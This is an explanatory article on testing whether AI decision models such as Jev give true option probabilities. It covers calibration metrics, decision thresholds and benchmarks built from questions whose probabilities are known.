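# Checking a model's option probabilities against known true probabilities

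## What it means for an option probability to be right

Some AI models answer a question from a fixed list of answers and attach a probability, called an option probability, to each one. Programs often act on these probabilities directly. For example, a program might approve a payment when the probability is above 0.95 and send every other case to a person. It is hard to check whether an option probability is right on an ordinary question, because the question comes with a correct answer but no correct probability. The check is much easier on a question designed so that the true probability is known.

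A bag holds 30 red and 70 blue marbles. Someone draws one at random and asks three models whether it is red or blue. The models put the probability of blue at 0.55, 0.70 and 0.99. All three rank blue first, so a test that counts correct answers gives them the same score on every draw. But only 0.70 is right, because 70 of the 100 marbles are blue.

### Four properties that are easy to confuse

Picking the likelier option asks least of a model. Any number above 0.50 for blue does it.

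Ranking compares a model's probabilities across several questions. Suppose one bag holds 55 blue marbles out of 100 and another holds 85. If a model gives the probability of drawing blue as 0.80 for the first bag and 0.99 for the second, both numbers are far too high, but they are in the right order. Machine-learning researchers call this ability to rank discrimination, and a model can have it and still pick the wrong options. *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Saha, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that screens an AI agent's logs for failures and returns 0.40 for every failed log and 0.10 for every sound one. The model ranks every failed log above every sound one, but a program that flags logs at 0.50 or above would miss all the failures.

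Calibration compares probabilities with frequencies. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, gives the usual condition:

P(y = 1 | f(x) = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1

Here f(x) is the probability the model returns for input x, and y is 1 if the event happens. Across all the cases where the model returned 0.70, the event should have happened 70% of the time. This condition applies only to the group as a whole, so the probability for any single case can still be wrong. For example, if a model answers equally many questions about the 55-blue bag and the 85-blue bag, and returns 0.70 for blue every time, blue comes up in (0.55 + 0.85) / 2 = 0.70 of the draws. The model is perfectly calibrated over these questions, even though each answer is 15 percentage points away from the true probability.

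Returning the true probability on each question is the most demanding property. The table sets four possible models against the two bags.

| Returned for 55-blue bag | Returned for 85-blue bag | Picks likelier colour | Ranks the bags by chance of blue | Calibrated over an even mix | True on each question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.49 | no | yes | no | no |
| 0.80 | 0.99 | yes | yes | no | no |
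| 0.70 | 0.70 | yes | no | yes | no |
| 0.55 | 0.85 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

A model that is true on every question is also calibrated, while the reverse fails. An article from the blog track of the machine-learning conference ICLR, ICLR Blogposts' *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?*, gives the identity that explains why. Write π for a returned probability and c for a particular input. Then

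P(event | π) = Σ P(event | c) · P(c | π), summed over all inputs c

The frequency within the group is the average of P(event | c) over its members. If the model returns the true probability for every input, each term equals π, and so does the average. Calibration requires only that the average equal π, so individual terms can lie well above or below it. Tests against known probabilities therefore check a stronger property than calibration in the strict sense.

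The stronger property also holds when the mix of questions changes. The model that returns 0.55 and 0.85 stays calibrated under any mix of the two bags. But if three quarters of the questions concern the 85-blue bag, blue comes up 77.5% of the time, and the model that always returns 0.70 is no longer calibrated, even though its outputs haven't changed. *Jev can't be calibrated* (Molas, 2026) bases its argument on this dependence of calibration on the mix of questions.

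### What a true probability is true of

The marble in the hand already has a colour, so a person who peeked would give blue a probability of 1 or 0. Insisting on 0.70 can seem odd.

The true probability of an answer is its probability given exactly the information in the question, computed from the rule that generated the question. Here the rule is a random draw from a bag of 100 marbles, 70 of which are blue. If the question gives only this information, the true probability of blue is 0.70, and a model that returns 0.70 is right even if the drawn marble turns out to be red. If the question adds that the drawn marble is striped, and that 20 of the bag's 25 striped marbles are red and the other 5 are blue, the true probability of blue drops to 5/25, or 0.20. Both figures are correct for the same marble and the same draw because the two questions give different information.

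A single draw can have a true probability because the rule that produced it can be used again. If the marble is put back, the marbles are shaken and another is drawn, with the question unchanged, the share of blue draws settles at 0.70 over many rounds. Dividing the 70 blue marbles by the total of 100 gives the same result without repeating the draw.

No known rule sets the probability of rain tomorrow. The ICLR Blogposts article observes that to check a single rain forecast, a forecaster would have to rewind time and replay the same day over and over. The standard definition of calibration therefore uses groups of forecasts, for example by counting how many of the days with a 70% forecast were wet. A single outcome is weak evidence, since drawing one blue marble is compatible with a probability of 0.55, 0.70 or 0.99 for blue and, if anything, favors 0.99. Constructed questions avoid this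 problem because their true probabilities are known. Porcedda (2026), in *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it*, built the dataset Sys1Cal-v1 from such questions, using a random generator that fixes the probability before it produces the question.

### Why the number matters

If software only ever used the top-ranked answer, 0.55 and 0.99 would be interchangeable. The difference shows when mistakes have costs.

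Let p be the probability that a statement is true. Let F be the cost of acting when the statement is false, and M the cost of failing to act when it is true. On average, acting costs (1 − p)F and not acting costs pM. A program should act when

(1 − p)F < pM, which is the same as p > F / (F + M)

Suppose a program can act on the statement "the marble is blue". Acting when the statement is false has a loss of F = 9, and holding back when it is true has a loss of M = 1, so the program acts only if the model's probability for the statement is above 0.90. If the model gives 0.70, the true probability, the expected loss is 2.70 for acting and 0.70 for holding back, so the program holds back. If the model gives 0.99, the program calculates expected losses of 0.09 and 0.99, so it acts. The true probability is still 0.70, so the average loss from acting is 2.70, nearly four times the loss from holding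 back.

The model that returns 0.55 does no harm here, because 0.55 and the true probability of 0.70 are both below the threshold of 0.90. With F = 3 and M = 2, the threshold drops to 0.60. The program that receives 0.55 still holds back, but its true expected loss is now 1.40, compared with 0.90 if it had acted. The program that receives 0.99 acts, which is now the right choice. A wrong probability does harm when it and the true probability fall on opposite sides of somebody's threshold, and whoever trains the model cannot know where all those thresholds will be.

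Developers often set a threshold without writing down how bad each kind of error is, but the threshold implies a ratio between them. *TypeSafe AI's Jev offers an alternative to LLMs*, an article on the technology site Tom's Hardware, describes a program that asks whether a customer wants a refund and offers refund options if the confidence is above 85%. By the formula, that cut-off makes sense if wrongly starting the refund dialogue is about 5.7 times as bad as missing a real request. The calculation fails if the true probability is 0.60 when the model reports 0.85. *Probabilistic Scores of Classifiers* (Fernandes Machado, Charpentier and colleagues, 2024) names payment defaults and medical risk, where the stakes are higher, as predictions that need accurate probabilities.

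With more than two actions the same reasoning picks the action of highest expected utility. Porcedda writes it as

a*(x) = argmax over a of Σ P(y | x) · u(a, y), summed over outcomes y

where u(a, y) is the utility of action a when the outcome is y. In Porcedda's worked case an agent can treat a statement as true, treat it as false, or hand it to a slower procedure. An error costs 100 and a handover costs 45. At a probability of 0.632, treating the statement as true has an expected cost of 36.8 and wins. At 0.400 that cost rises to 60, and treating the statement as false wins with 40. Handover is the cheapest action only between 0.45 and 0.55, so the marble model that returns 0.55 would leave the agent exactly indifferent.

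A serious objection is that a developer with labelled cases needs only good ranking, not true probabilities. The developer can try different thresholds on those cases and keep the one with the lowest loss. The ICLR Blogposts article proves a version of this for any score that preserves the order of the true probabilities. In its example without labels, an image classifier is right on 80% of one half of its images and 20% of the other half. A second model estimates the chance that the classifier is right as 0.9 for the first half and 0.7 for the second. A cut-off of 0.8 would select only the first half. But a user who wanted 80% accuracy and trusted the estimates would accept every image, because the estimates average 0.8, and would get 50% accuracy.

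The objection holds where labels exist. But much of the appeal of a general-purpose model is that it works on a new task before anyone has labelled any data. The user then has to set the threshold using only the possible losses and the probability the model returns. Calibration over the group lets the user estimate average losses in advance, but choosing the action with the lowest expected loss in each case requires the true probability for that case.

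### Four ways to obtain the number

The method for getting a probability varies between models, and different methods can give different numbers for the same model. A test result therefore applies only to the model and the method used together.

A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Before each token, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software can read off the probabilities of two options, such as "red" and "blue", and rescale them to sum to 1. CAPPr's *Why predict probabilities?* documents a programming library that works this way and returns a probability for each listed completion of a prompt. However, the same answer can be written in many ways. "Blue", "blue" and "it is blue" each take a share of the probability, and Roitman notes that adding up every sequence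 that expresses the same decision takes a lot of computation and is often intractable.

A user can also ask the model to state a probability, such as "70%". This requires no access to the model's internals, but Roitman considers the stated numbers notoriously unreliable.

A third readout is the share of blue answers when the model is asked the same question many times, with some randomness in how it selects tokens. If the model answers blue with an underlying probability q, the share of blue in N independent answers estimates q with a standard error of √(q(1 − q)/N), which is largest at q = 0.5. From this Roitman derives that estimating q to within ±ε, with 95% confidence, takes up to 0.96/ε² answers: 97 for a margin of 0.10, 385 for 0.05 and 9,604 for 0.01. But q is only the model's own tendency, and it may be far from the true probability. A model that always gives the likelier colour would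 answer blue 100% of the time on the 70-blue bag, and each answer would be the best available choice.

The remaining readout is a typed output. The developer lists the permitted answers, and the model returns a probability for each without writing any text.

### Decision models and the claim made for Jev

Models built around typed outputs are called decision models, or System One models, after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's name for fast, intuitive thinking. TypeSafe AI announced Jev, the model that made the category popular, in September 2026. The Indian Express reported that TypeSafe opened it to everyone on 21 September. A program sends Jev a set of questions and a "state", which is any text or data relevant to them, and Jev answers the questions in parallel.

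Each question has one of three answer types. Noul returns the probability that a statement is true. Choice returns a distribution over named options. Score returns a distribution over ordered levels. Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026) records all three on a support ticket from a customer whose payouts keep failing:

- Choice, asked which of four teams should take the ticket, gave billing 0.97.
- Noul gave 0.89 that the customer needs a reply the same day, and 0.07 that the customer wants a refund.
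- Score, asked how frustrated the customer is on a scale of calm, mildly annoyed, frustrated and angry, gave frustrated 0.66 and an expected level of 2.34.

An expected level is the average of the level numbers, weighted by their probabilities. The expected level of 2.34 fits a scale numbered from 0 to 3 with the remaining 0.34 probability on "angry", since 0.66 × 2 + 0.34 × 3 = 2.34.

The marble question can be posed as a Noul ("the marble is blue") or as a Choice between red and blue, and the true probability of blue is 0.70 in both. Describing the bag marble by marble would test counting as well as probability, and TypeSafe lists unreliable counting among Jev 1.13's weaknesses, according to Tech Trenches' *The First AI Model That Scared Me Can’t Write a Sentence*.

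Other companies followed quickly. Saha lists decision models from Perplexity, Liquid, Cloudflare and OpenAI. OpenAI made its Decisions API generally available on 22 October 2026, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、判断処理に特化した「Decisions API」を一般提供 GPT-6 Lunaを基盤に高速化* (2026). The API's answer types, named predicate, choice and score, closely match Jev's.

TypeSafe's central claim is that all of Jev's answers come with calibrated probabilities. The company's founder, Almeida (2026), makes this claim in the launch announcement, *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, and credits a training method named Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions. Almeida explains "calibrated" with the phrase "higher confidence means higher accuracy", which describes ranking. The model in the table that returns 0.80 and 0.99 fits that description but is badly miscalibrated. Almeida also promises "epistemically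 honest probabilities", which sounds more like the true probability on each question. Porcedda objects that no public test supports the calibration claim.

In an early outside check, *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*, Islam (2026) had Jev sort messages from the public dataset Banking77 into 77 kinds of request. Answers with a probability of 1.0 were right 97.5% of the time, and answers between 0.6 and 0.7 were right 44% of the time. The more confident group was more accurate, but a calibrated model would have been right on 60 to 70% of the less confident answers. Banking77 gives a correct label for each message but no true probability, so the check can measure calibration only across groups of answers, not how far off the probability of any single answer was.

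## What confidence benchmarks measure and what they leave untested

Islam's check of Jev on banking messages used the same basic method as most calibration tests. The method requires questions with correct answers, called labels, and a model that returns probabilities. The result is usually a single number, the expected calibration error (ECE).

### From labelled questions to ECE

For each question, the tester records the model's confidence, which is the probability of the option it ranks first, and whether that option matches the label. The tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence. Many studies use 15 bins of equal width, so the top bin holds every answer with confidence above about 0.93. For each bin, the tester calculates the mean confidence and the accuracy, which is the share of answers that match their labels.

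A reliability diagram groups answers into bins by confidence and plots accuracy against confidence, with one point per bin. The points lie on the diagonal if the model is calibrated, below it if the model is overconfident, and above it if the model is underconfident. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, recommends placing each point at the mean confidence of its bin. Some diagrams use the centre of the bin instead, which is misleading when most answers in the bin have confidences near one end of its range.

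ECE is the average vertical distance from the diagonal, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|, summed over all bins b

Suppose a model gives 200 answers. In one bin, 120 answers have a mean confidence of 0.95 and 108 of them are right, an accuracy of 0.90. In another, 80 answers have a mean confidence of 0.65 and 40 are right, an accuracy of 0.50. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.09.

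The bins make this number too low, because errors in opposite directions cancel inside a bin. Kumar, Liang and Ma prove in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) that the binned error never exceeds the true calibration error. They also construct cases where the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49, on a scale from 0 to 1. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, one image classifier's error was about 0.02 when measured with 15 bins, but finer bins showed that it was at least twice that.

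Chance raises the measured expected calibration error (ECE). If a perfectly calibrated model answers 500 questions, each with a confidence of 0.80, it will rarely get exactly 400 right. This variation alone produces an average ECE of about 0.014.

Researchers measure ranking separately, usually with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). For yes/no questions, AUROC is the chance that the model gave a random yes case a higher probability than a random no case, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means the model ranks the cases no better than chance, and 1 means it ranks every yes above every no. AUROC depends only on the order of the probabilities, so it stays the same if they change but their order doesn't.

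### Three kinds of calibration

With more than two options, calibration can mean several things. Let h(x) be the whole distribution that the model returns for question x, h_k(x) the probability of option k, c(x) the option ranked first, and y the correct option. The three usual conditions are:

- Top-label calibration: P(y = c(x) | confidence = p) = p, for every p
- Class-wise calibration: P(y = k | h_k(x) = p) = p, for every option k and every p
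- Full calibration: P(y = k | h(x) = q) = q_k, for every option k and every distribution q

ECE, as most studies report it, tests only top-label calibration. But Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, call this condition "confidence calibration" and use "top-label" for a stricter version that must hold separately for each option the model ranks first.

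Their example shows why they want the stricter version. A model predicts disease 1 for half of all patients and disease 2 for the other half, always with a confidence of 0.6. It is right for 20% of the first half and 100% of the second. Its overall accuracy is therefore 60% and its ECE is zero, even though its confidence is off by 0.4 in each half. Gupta and Ramdas found a milder case in a real image classifier. Among its answers with a confidence between 0.5 and 0.6, average accuracy almost exactly matched confidence, but accuracy was about 0.2 for one predicted category and about 0.9 for another.

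Class-wise calibration also covers the options a model ranks below its first choice. Kumar and colleagues give a medical example in which a system might assign 50% to a benign tumour, 10% to an aggressive cancer and 40% to a long list of other conditions. The doctor needs the probability of the aggressive cancer to be right, as well as that of the benign tumour.

But class-wise calibration can still fail when a program adds the probabilities of several options. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum, 2024) gives the example of an image model that is calibrated for "cat" and for "dog", yet the sum of the two probabilities can be a poor estimate of the chance that the picture shows one or the other. The images given 0.2 for cat are a different group from those given 0.2 for dog, and neither group need match the images on which the two add up to 0.4.

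Full calibration rules this out, but it is hard to test with labels. The tester has to group questions for which the model gave the same or nearly the same distribution across all the options. Even with every probability rounded to a tenth, there are 11 possible distributions over 2 options, 286 over 4 and 92,378 over 10. Gopalan and colleagues prove that telling a fully calibrated model from one that is far from calibrated takes a number of labelled examples that grows exponentially with the number of options. Gupta and Ramdas put the practical limit at 4 or 5 options.

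Yes/no questions are easy to test because the probability of "no" is one minus the probability of "yes". A test that bins answers by the probability of "yes" therefore covers the whole distribution.

### Wrong probabilities that pass

A model can rank well but give probabilities that are too extreme. For example, it might return the square of the true odds, where the odds are the probability of yes divided by the probability of no. A true probability of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1, so the model returns odds of 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94. A true probability of 0.5 stays at 0.50, and 0.2 drops to 0.06.

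The order is unchanged, so AUROC is the same as for a model that returns the true probability every time. If the three kinds of question are equally common, AUROC is 0.77 for both. (Even the true probabilities cannot give an AUROC of 1 here, since a statement with a probability of 0.2 is sometimes true.) Accuracy is also the same. The ECE is about 0.094, so a calibration test would detect the problem, but a study that reports only accuracy and AUROC would miss it.

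A developer with labelled data can also correct this model's probabilities with temperature scaling, a standard method that raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. The developer chooses T to fit the labelled data. Here T = 2 takes the square root of the odds, which restores the true probabilities. In general, a fitted T above 1 means the model was overconfident, and one below 1 means it was underconfident.

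ECE fails in a different case, when the errors are in the options the model ranks below first. Suppose a bag holds 60 blue, 30 red and 10 green marbles, so the true probabilities are always (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and the model always returns (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). It ranks blue first with a confidence of 0.6 and is right 60% of the time, so its top-label ECE is zero even though it has swapped the probabilities of red and green. A program that prepares for every colour with a probability above 0.2 would prepare for green and ignore red, which is three times as likely. A class-wise test would reveal the swap, because red comes up in 30% of the draws where the model gave it 0.1.

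A model can be fully calibrated and still return wrong probabilities. The model that returned 0.70 for both marble bags was fully calibrated, since with two options one probability determines the whole distribution. The same happens if the true probability of yes is 0.9 for half the questions and 0.5 for the other half, and the model returns 0.7 for all of them. Every answer is wrong by 0.2, but no calibration test can detect the error.

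More labels would not help. If every question in a second test had a true probability of 0.7 and the model returned 0.7 each time, that test would have the same record as the first, with 0.7 on every line and a yes on about 70% of them. Any score computed only from returned probabilities and labels, including ECE and AUROC, would be the same on average in both tests.

The tester therefore needs to know more about the questions. Lane describes a grouping diagram, which uses features of the input to split the cases in each bin into groups whose accuracy differs as much as possible. This could separate the 0.9 questions from the 0.5 questions if some available feature distinguishes them. But each new group could also be a mixture, and the labels would not show it.

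### One label per question

To find the true probability of one question from outcomes alone, a tester would need many independent outcomes of that same question. The number needed to fix a probability p to within ±ε, with 95% confidence, is roughly

n = 1.96² · p(1 − p) / ε²

For a probability of 0.8, this formula gives 246 outcomes for a margin of 0.05 and 6,147 for a margin of 0.01. Roitman's count of repeated model answers comes from the same formula, but here every outcome has to be a new event, such as another draw from the bag, so asking the model again doesn't add an outcome.

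An ordinary benchmark has one label per question, which records whether the event happened but not how likely it was. Lane illustrates the problem with two cases that were both given a probability of 0.7. Even when 0.7 is exactly right, the apparent error is 0.3 if the event happened and 0.7 if it did not.

Binning works around this by pooling outcomes from different questions. If a bin holds 246 answers with an accuracy near 0.8, the tester knows the bin's accuracy to within about 0.05, but still doesn't know the true probability for any question in it. Unlikely options need even more data for a useful margin. Estimating a probability of 0.02 to within 0.01 takes 753 outcomes.

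Many benchmark questions also involve no chance. Suppose a model knows the capitals of 80% of countries, guesses wrongly for the rest, and gives every answer a confidence of 0.80. The model is calibrated, even though the probability that Canberra is the capital of Australia is 1, not 0.80. In a test like this, confidence is a forecast of the model's own error rate. Such a forecast is useful for deciding which answers to send to a person, but it is only weak evidence that the model can handle a question like the marble draw, where the information given doesn't determine the answer.

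### How closely Jev's confidence matches its accuracy

Three label-based evaluations measure the calibration of decision models. In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) sent 346,009 requests to Jev 1.13.0, using 37 public datasets that range from film reviews to contract clauses. They wrote one question template per dataset, tried it on 20 examples and then froze it. They also sent the same requests to two open language models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-E4B, and read the option probabilities from the models' token probabilities. They calculated expected calibration error (ECE) with 15 bins, grouping Choice questions by confidence and Nouls by the probability of yes.

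| ECE | Jev 1.13.0 | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice, 22 datasets pooled | 0.028 | 0.063 | 0.208 |
| One Noul per request, 8 datasets pooled | 0.052 | 0.113 | 0.123 |
| Several Nouls per request, pooled | 0.168 | 0.119 | 0.161 |
| Average over 33 datasets | 0.074 | 0.075 | 0.184 |

The first row favours Jev because three large datasets supply 63% of the pooled answers. When each of the 22 Choice datasets counts equally, Jev's average is 0.061. Over all 33 datasets with a Choice or Noul question, Jev's lead over Qwen disappears, so on this measure the token probabilities of an ordinary language model were just as well calibrated.

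Jev was overconfident on 20 of the 22 Choice datasets, and its ECE was highest where its accuracy was low. The highest ECE, 0.279, was on an emotion dataset whose labels come from hashtags. Wrong labels may account for some of that error, since they make correct answers count as mistakes.

The third row comes from requests that ask many yes/no questions at once, for example whether a text expresses each of 28 emotions. Only 4.1% of the correct answers were yes, but Jev's average probability of yes was 0.209. Its ranking was still good. On a dataset of unfair clauses in terms of service, its AUROC was 0.994, but its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was only 0.499 at a threshold of 0.5. Tuning the thresholds on 1,000 labelled examples raised the F1 score to 0.748. Jev's result resembles the squared-odds case because the ranking is nearly perfect but the probabilities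 are unreliable.

*OmniDecisionBench* (2026) extends this kind of test to images, with 192,975 records from 45 public datasets. Jev 1.14 had an accuracy of 80.14% and a top-label ECE of 4.50% on the datasets with discrete answers, with each dataset weighted equally. The language model Gemma 4 31B had an ECE of 20.98%. These figures are not directly comparable with those in the table because the Jev version and the questions differ.

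The benchmark also shows that average calibration can stay stable while confidence on individual questions becomes less reliable. When the researchers replaced the text of the answer options with images of that text, the difference between Jev's mean confidence and its accuracy barely changed. But the error rate among the more confident half of its answers rose from 3.23% to 8.82%. Confidence had become too high on some questions and too low on others, and these differences cancelled out in the average.

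Thresholds did not always carry over to new datasets. The researchers tuned a threshold on some datasets to keep errors at 5%, then applied it to a dataset left out of the tuning. Of the Choice answers accepted using Jev's confidence, 5.46% were wrong in one version of this test and 10.82% in another.

A model may also have seen the questions in a public dataset during training. Deußer and colleagues found that on MMLU, a well-known set of exam questions, Jev answered 94.3% of the calculation-heavy questions correctly and 91.3% of the others. Yet TypeSafe lists arithmetic as a weakness, and both open models did worse on the calculation questions. The researchers think the most plausible explanation is that Jev saw the questions in training, but they cannot confirm it. Memorised answers would be confident and correct, so they would lower the ECE without improving Jev's probabilities on new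 questions.

*Typedbench* (Sharma, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with seven programs that write new questions and derive the labels from stated rules. One rule sets the priority of a support ticket from 0 to 4. It starts with the urgency of the problem, adds a point if the customer is angry and another if they have a gold or enterprise account, and caps the total at 4.

They also estimate how much ECE chance alone would produce. For each set of answers, they keep the model's confidences but replace the real results with random ones, so that an answer with a confidence of 0.80 counts as right with a probability of 0.80. They compute the ECE of these simulated results, repeat the process 200 times, and call the average the null ECE. This is the ECE a perfectly calibrated model with the same confidences would get. The ratio of the real ECE to the null ECE should be about 1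 for a calibrated model, though chance can raise it to about 1.5.

On four main questions with 500 items each, Jev 1.13.0 had ratios of 1.8, 1.9, 2.2 and 4.3. The excess is hard to attribute to chance, though it may be small in absolute terms. The null ECE in these tests can be as low as 0.002 when a model is nearly certain of its answers, and the ratio of 4.3 comes from a phishing question that Jev answered correctly 98.4% of the time. Jev was underconfident here, whereas Deußer and colleagues found the opposite on most Choice datasets with the same version, so a developer can't assume one correction will suit every task.

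### Evidence about the other options

For a Choice among 77 options, top-label ECE checks only the probability of the model's top option. This limitation matters less when confidence is high. If a confidence of 0.97 is right for a question, the other options share 0.03, and none of their probabilities can be wrong by more than that. If a confidence of 0.40 is right, the model can distribute the remaining 0.60 incorrectly without affecting the ECE. The ECE of 0.028 for Jev's Choice answers is therefore good evidence about its very confident answers but poor evidence about the distributions behind its less confident ones. The Noul results are more informative because they are binned by the probability of yes. For Score questions, Deußer and colleagues report no ECE and instead compare Jev's expected levels with human ratings.

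Some indirect evidence comes from log loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave the correct option, wherever it ranked that option. On 72,811 Choice questions in *OmniDecisionBench*, Jev had the lowest ECE of the five models, at 0.026, but its log loss was 0.476, compared with 0.364 for d3-27B, an open decision model. Temperature scaling lowered Jev's log loss to 0.445 but raised its ECE to 0.063.

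The likely reason is that Jev sometimes gives the correct option almost no probability. Its interface can return exact zeros, which the benchmark replaces with 10⁻¹² so that the logarithm is defined. A correct option at that floor has a loss of 27.6, so if this happened in 1% of answers, it would add 0.28 to the average. ECE counts such an answer as wrong, as it would if the correct option had received 0.30. The benchmark does not report how often zeros fell on correct options. The log loss also can't show how far Jev's distributions are from the true probabilities, because nobody knows what loss the true probabilities would have had on these questions.

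Decisions that use the whole distribution give more direct evidence. Sharma and colleagues assigned a penalty of 2 for each level by which a ticket's priority was too low and 1 for each level by which it was too high. Choosing Jev's top-ranked level gave a total penalty of 1,080 per 10,000 tickets, while choosing the level with the lowest expected penalty, computed from all of Jev's probabilities, gave 2,300. The second method could not have done worse with true probabilities. The rule and the ticket together determine the priority, so the correct level has a true probability of 1. Jev gave the level above its top choice enough probability for the second method to move many tickets up, and most of those had already been at the right level.

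The phishing question had a similar result. Sharma and colleagues counted a missed attack as 20 times as bad as a false alarm, so a program should flag any email with a probability of phishing above 1/21, or 4.8%. Jev ranked nearly every email correctly, but it gave almost all the legitimate ones a probability above 4.8%, so the program flagged 498 of 500 emails.

One variant of the ticket question comes close to having a known probability between 0 and 1. The researchers deleted the customer's account type, which left two neighbouring priority levels possible, and expected a calibrated model to split its probability between them. Jev still put an average of 0.89 on its top level, while three open decision models of different sizes, all named Kev, put between 0.28 and 0.51 on theirs.

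Jev's answer looks far too confident, but the test can't show whether it is. The rule adds a point for gold and enterprise accounts, so a reader could assume that a ticket with no account type earns no point. The question also doesn't give the share of customers who have such accounts. Without that share, nobody can compute the right probability, which could be 0.50, 0.89 or something else.

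## Writing questions whose true probabilities are known

A writer can avoid the gap in the ticket question by first choosing the rule that produces the outcomes, including every probability in it, and then writing a question from that rule. The writer next decides how much of the rule to show the model.

### Three designs

Suppose the rule is a random draw from a bag of 70 blue and 30 red marbles. A writer can ask a model about this draw in three ways.

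| Design | What the question supplies | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | "The probability of drawing blue is 0.70." | Returning a given probability without distorting it |
| Calculable probability | "The bag holds 70 blue and 30 red marbles, all equally likely to come out." | Working out a probability from facts |
| Withheld rule | The colours of 50 earlier draws, and nothing about what the bag holds | Learning a probability from labelled examples |

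Stating the probability in the question isolates one possible fault, that the model reports probabilities badly. If the question gives 0.70 and the model returns 0.95, neither bad arithmetic nor missing knowledge can explain the error. When the model has to calculate the probability, the same 0.95 could come from a wrong calculation or from a right one that the model reports badly. When the model has to infer the rule from examples, it may also have learned the wrong pattern.

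Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) withhold the rule in *ProbabilityBench*. They contrast their benchmark with BLInD, an earlier dataset whose text gives the probabilities in a network of linked events and asks for the probability of one event. In their view, BLInD tests reasoning about probabilities rather than a model's own uncertainty about an outcome.

A question about chance can also have a certain answer. *Intern-Decision* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a family of open decision models and includes one of their training questions. A bin holds 40 tokens, 3 of them gold, and someone draws 5 without putting any back. Is the probability of drawing at least one gold token above 0.45? The probability is 0.34, so the answer is no, and the true probability of "no" is 1. A model that returned 0.66 for "no" would be giving the chance of drawing no gold instead of the chance that the answer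 is no.

### Stated and calculable questions in Sys1Cal-v1

Porcedda's dataset Sys1Cal-v1 contains 92 problems, each about whether a proposition is true. They fall into six families, which Porcedda chose to find out how difficult a problem can get before a model's probabilities go wrong:

- Explicit probability: the question states the number.
- Frequency: the question gives counts of objects.
- Compound probability: the model has to combine the chances of several events.
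- Conditional probability: only the cases where some other event happened count.
- Bayes' rule: the model has to reason back from evidence to its cause.
- Sequential updating: several pieces of evidence arrive one after another.

One explicit-probability item gives the probability of A as 0.105263157895, which is 2/19, and the probability of not-A as 0.894736842105. The proposition is "Event A is true." Because "Event A" has no content, general knowledge cannot help or mislead the model.

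Porcedda wrote each problem in several formats, about four on average, for a total of 365 renderings. Here are some of them.

| Format | What the model receives | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio | A to not-A is 0:1 | 0 |
| Prose | A sentence saying that A has probability 0 and the other outcome has the rest | 0 |
| Distractor | The probabilities 0 and 1, plus irrelevant metadata | 0 |
| Counts | 800 zors and 200 nifs, each object equally likely | 0.8 |
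| Scaled counts | 80,000 zors and 20,000 nifs | 0.8 |
| Table | One row for 40 zors, one for 10 nifs | 0.8 |
| Nested data | 74 cases of A with B, 48 of A without B, 79 of B without A, 55 of neither; the question concerns A given B | 74/153 = 0.484 |

The model has to answer every item as a Noul, as a Choice between "False" and "True", and as a Score with ten levels from "Completely false" to "Completely true". The true probability applies directly to the Noul and the Choice. For the Score, Porcedda numbers the levels from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/9 and compares the expected level with the true probability. This is a looser test because very different distributions can have almost the same expected level. If the true probability is 0.8, a model could come close to it by putting 0.8 on "Completely true" and 0.2 on "Completely false", or by putting everything on the eighth level, which has the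 value 0.78.

Porcedda acknowledges that the wording comes from templates and that the problems cover little of what people ask models. The dataset also has only true-or-false propositions, so it can't show whether a model divides probability correctly among several outcomes.

### Several outcomes in the Intern-Decision set

Zhu and colleagues built 96 cases, many with more than two options. The cases cover 24 kinds of random process, including dice, lottery tickets, backup generators, noisy sensors and shared birthdays. Each process appears with two settings, which differ in their numbers or in how someone observes the result, and each setting appears with its options in two orders.

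In one case, someone rolls a fair six-sided die and the options run from 1 to 8. The true probability is 1/6 for each of the first six options and 0 for the other two. In another case, a drawer starts with six red and four blue socks, someone removes three red ones, and someone else draws a sock at random. Three red and four blue socks remain, so the true probabilities are 3/7 for red and 4/7 for blue.

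A program calculates every answer as an exact fraction. It counts outcomes where that is practical and uses standard formulas for longer processes, such as a gambler who keeps betting until the money runs out. The answers never come from simulations or from another model.

### From parameters to answer with Bayes' rule

Both datasets include problems that need Bayes' rule. One of the 24 processes in the Intern-Decision set is a test for defective products, and the question states how common defects are. The following numbers are only an illustration.

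A factory makes parts, and 5% of them are defective. A scanner flags 90% of the defective parts and 10% of the sound ones. The scanner flags a part chosen at random. What is the probability that it is defective?

Out of 1,000 parts, 50 are defective and the scanner flags 45 of them. The other 950 are sound and the scanner flags 95 of those. Of the 140 flagged parts, 45 are defective:

P(defective | flagged) = (0.05 × 0.90) / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 0.045 / 0.140 = 9/28 ≈ 0.321

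The choice of numbers affects how easily a wrong method can be detected. A common mistake is to ignore how rare defects are and answer 0.90, the scanner's detection rate. Here the correct answer is 0.321, so the mistake is easy to see. But if half of all parts were defective, the correct answer would be 0.45/0.50, or 0.90, and a model that only copied the detection rate would appear to have solved the problem.

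Now suppose that a second scan also flags the part. If it has the same error rates as the first scan and its errors are independent of the first scan's, the probability rises to 0.81. If the second result is only a copy of the first, it adds no information and the probability stays at 0.321. Without a description of how the scans are related, "two scans flagged the part" does not determine a single true probability. Zhu and colleagues include both independent and correlated tests among their processes, so a model has to read how the results were produced.

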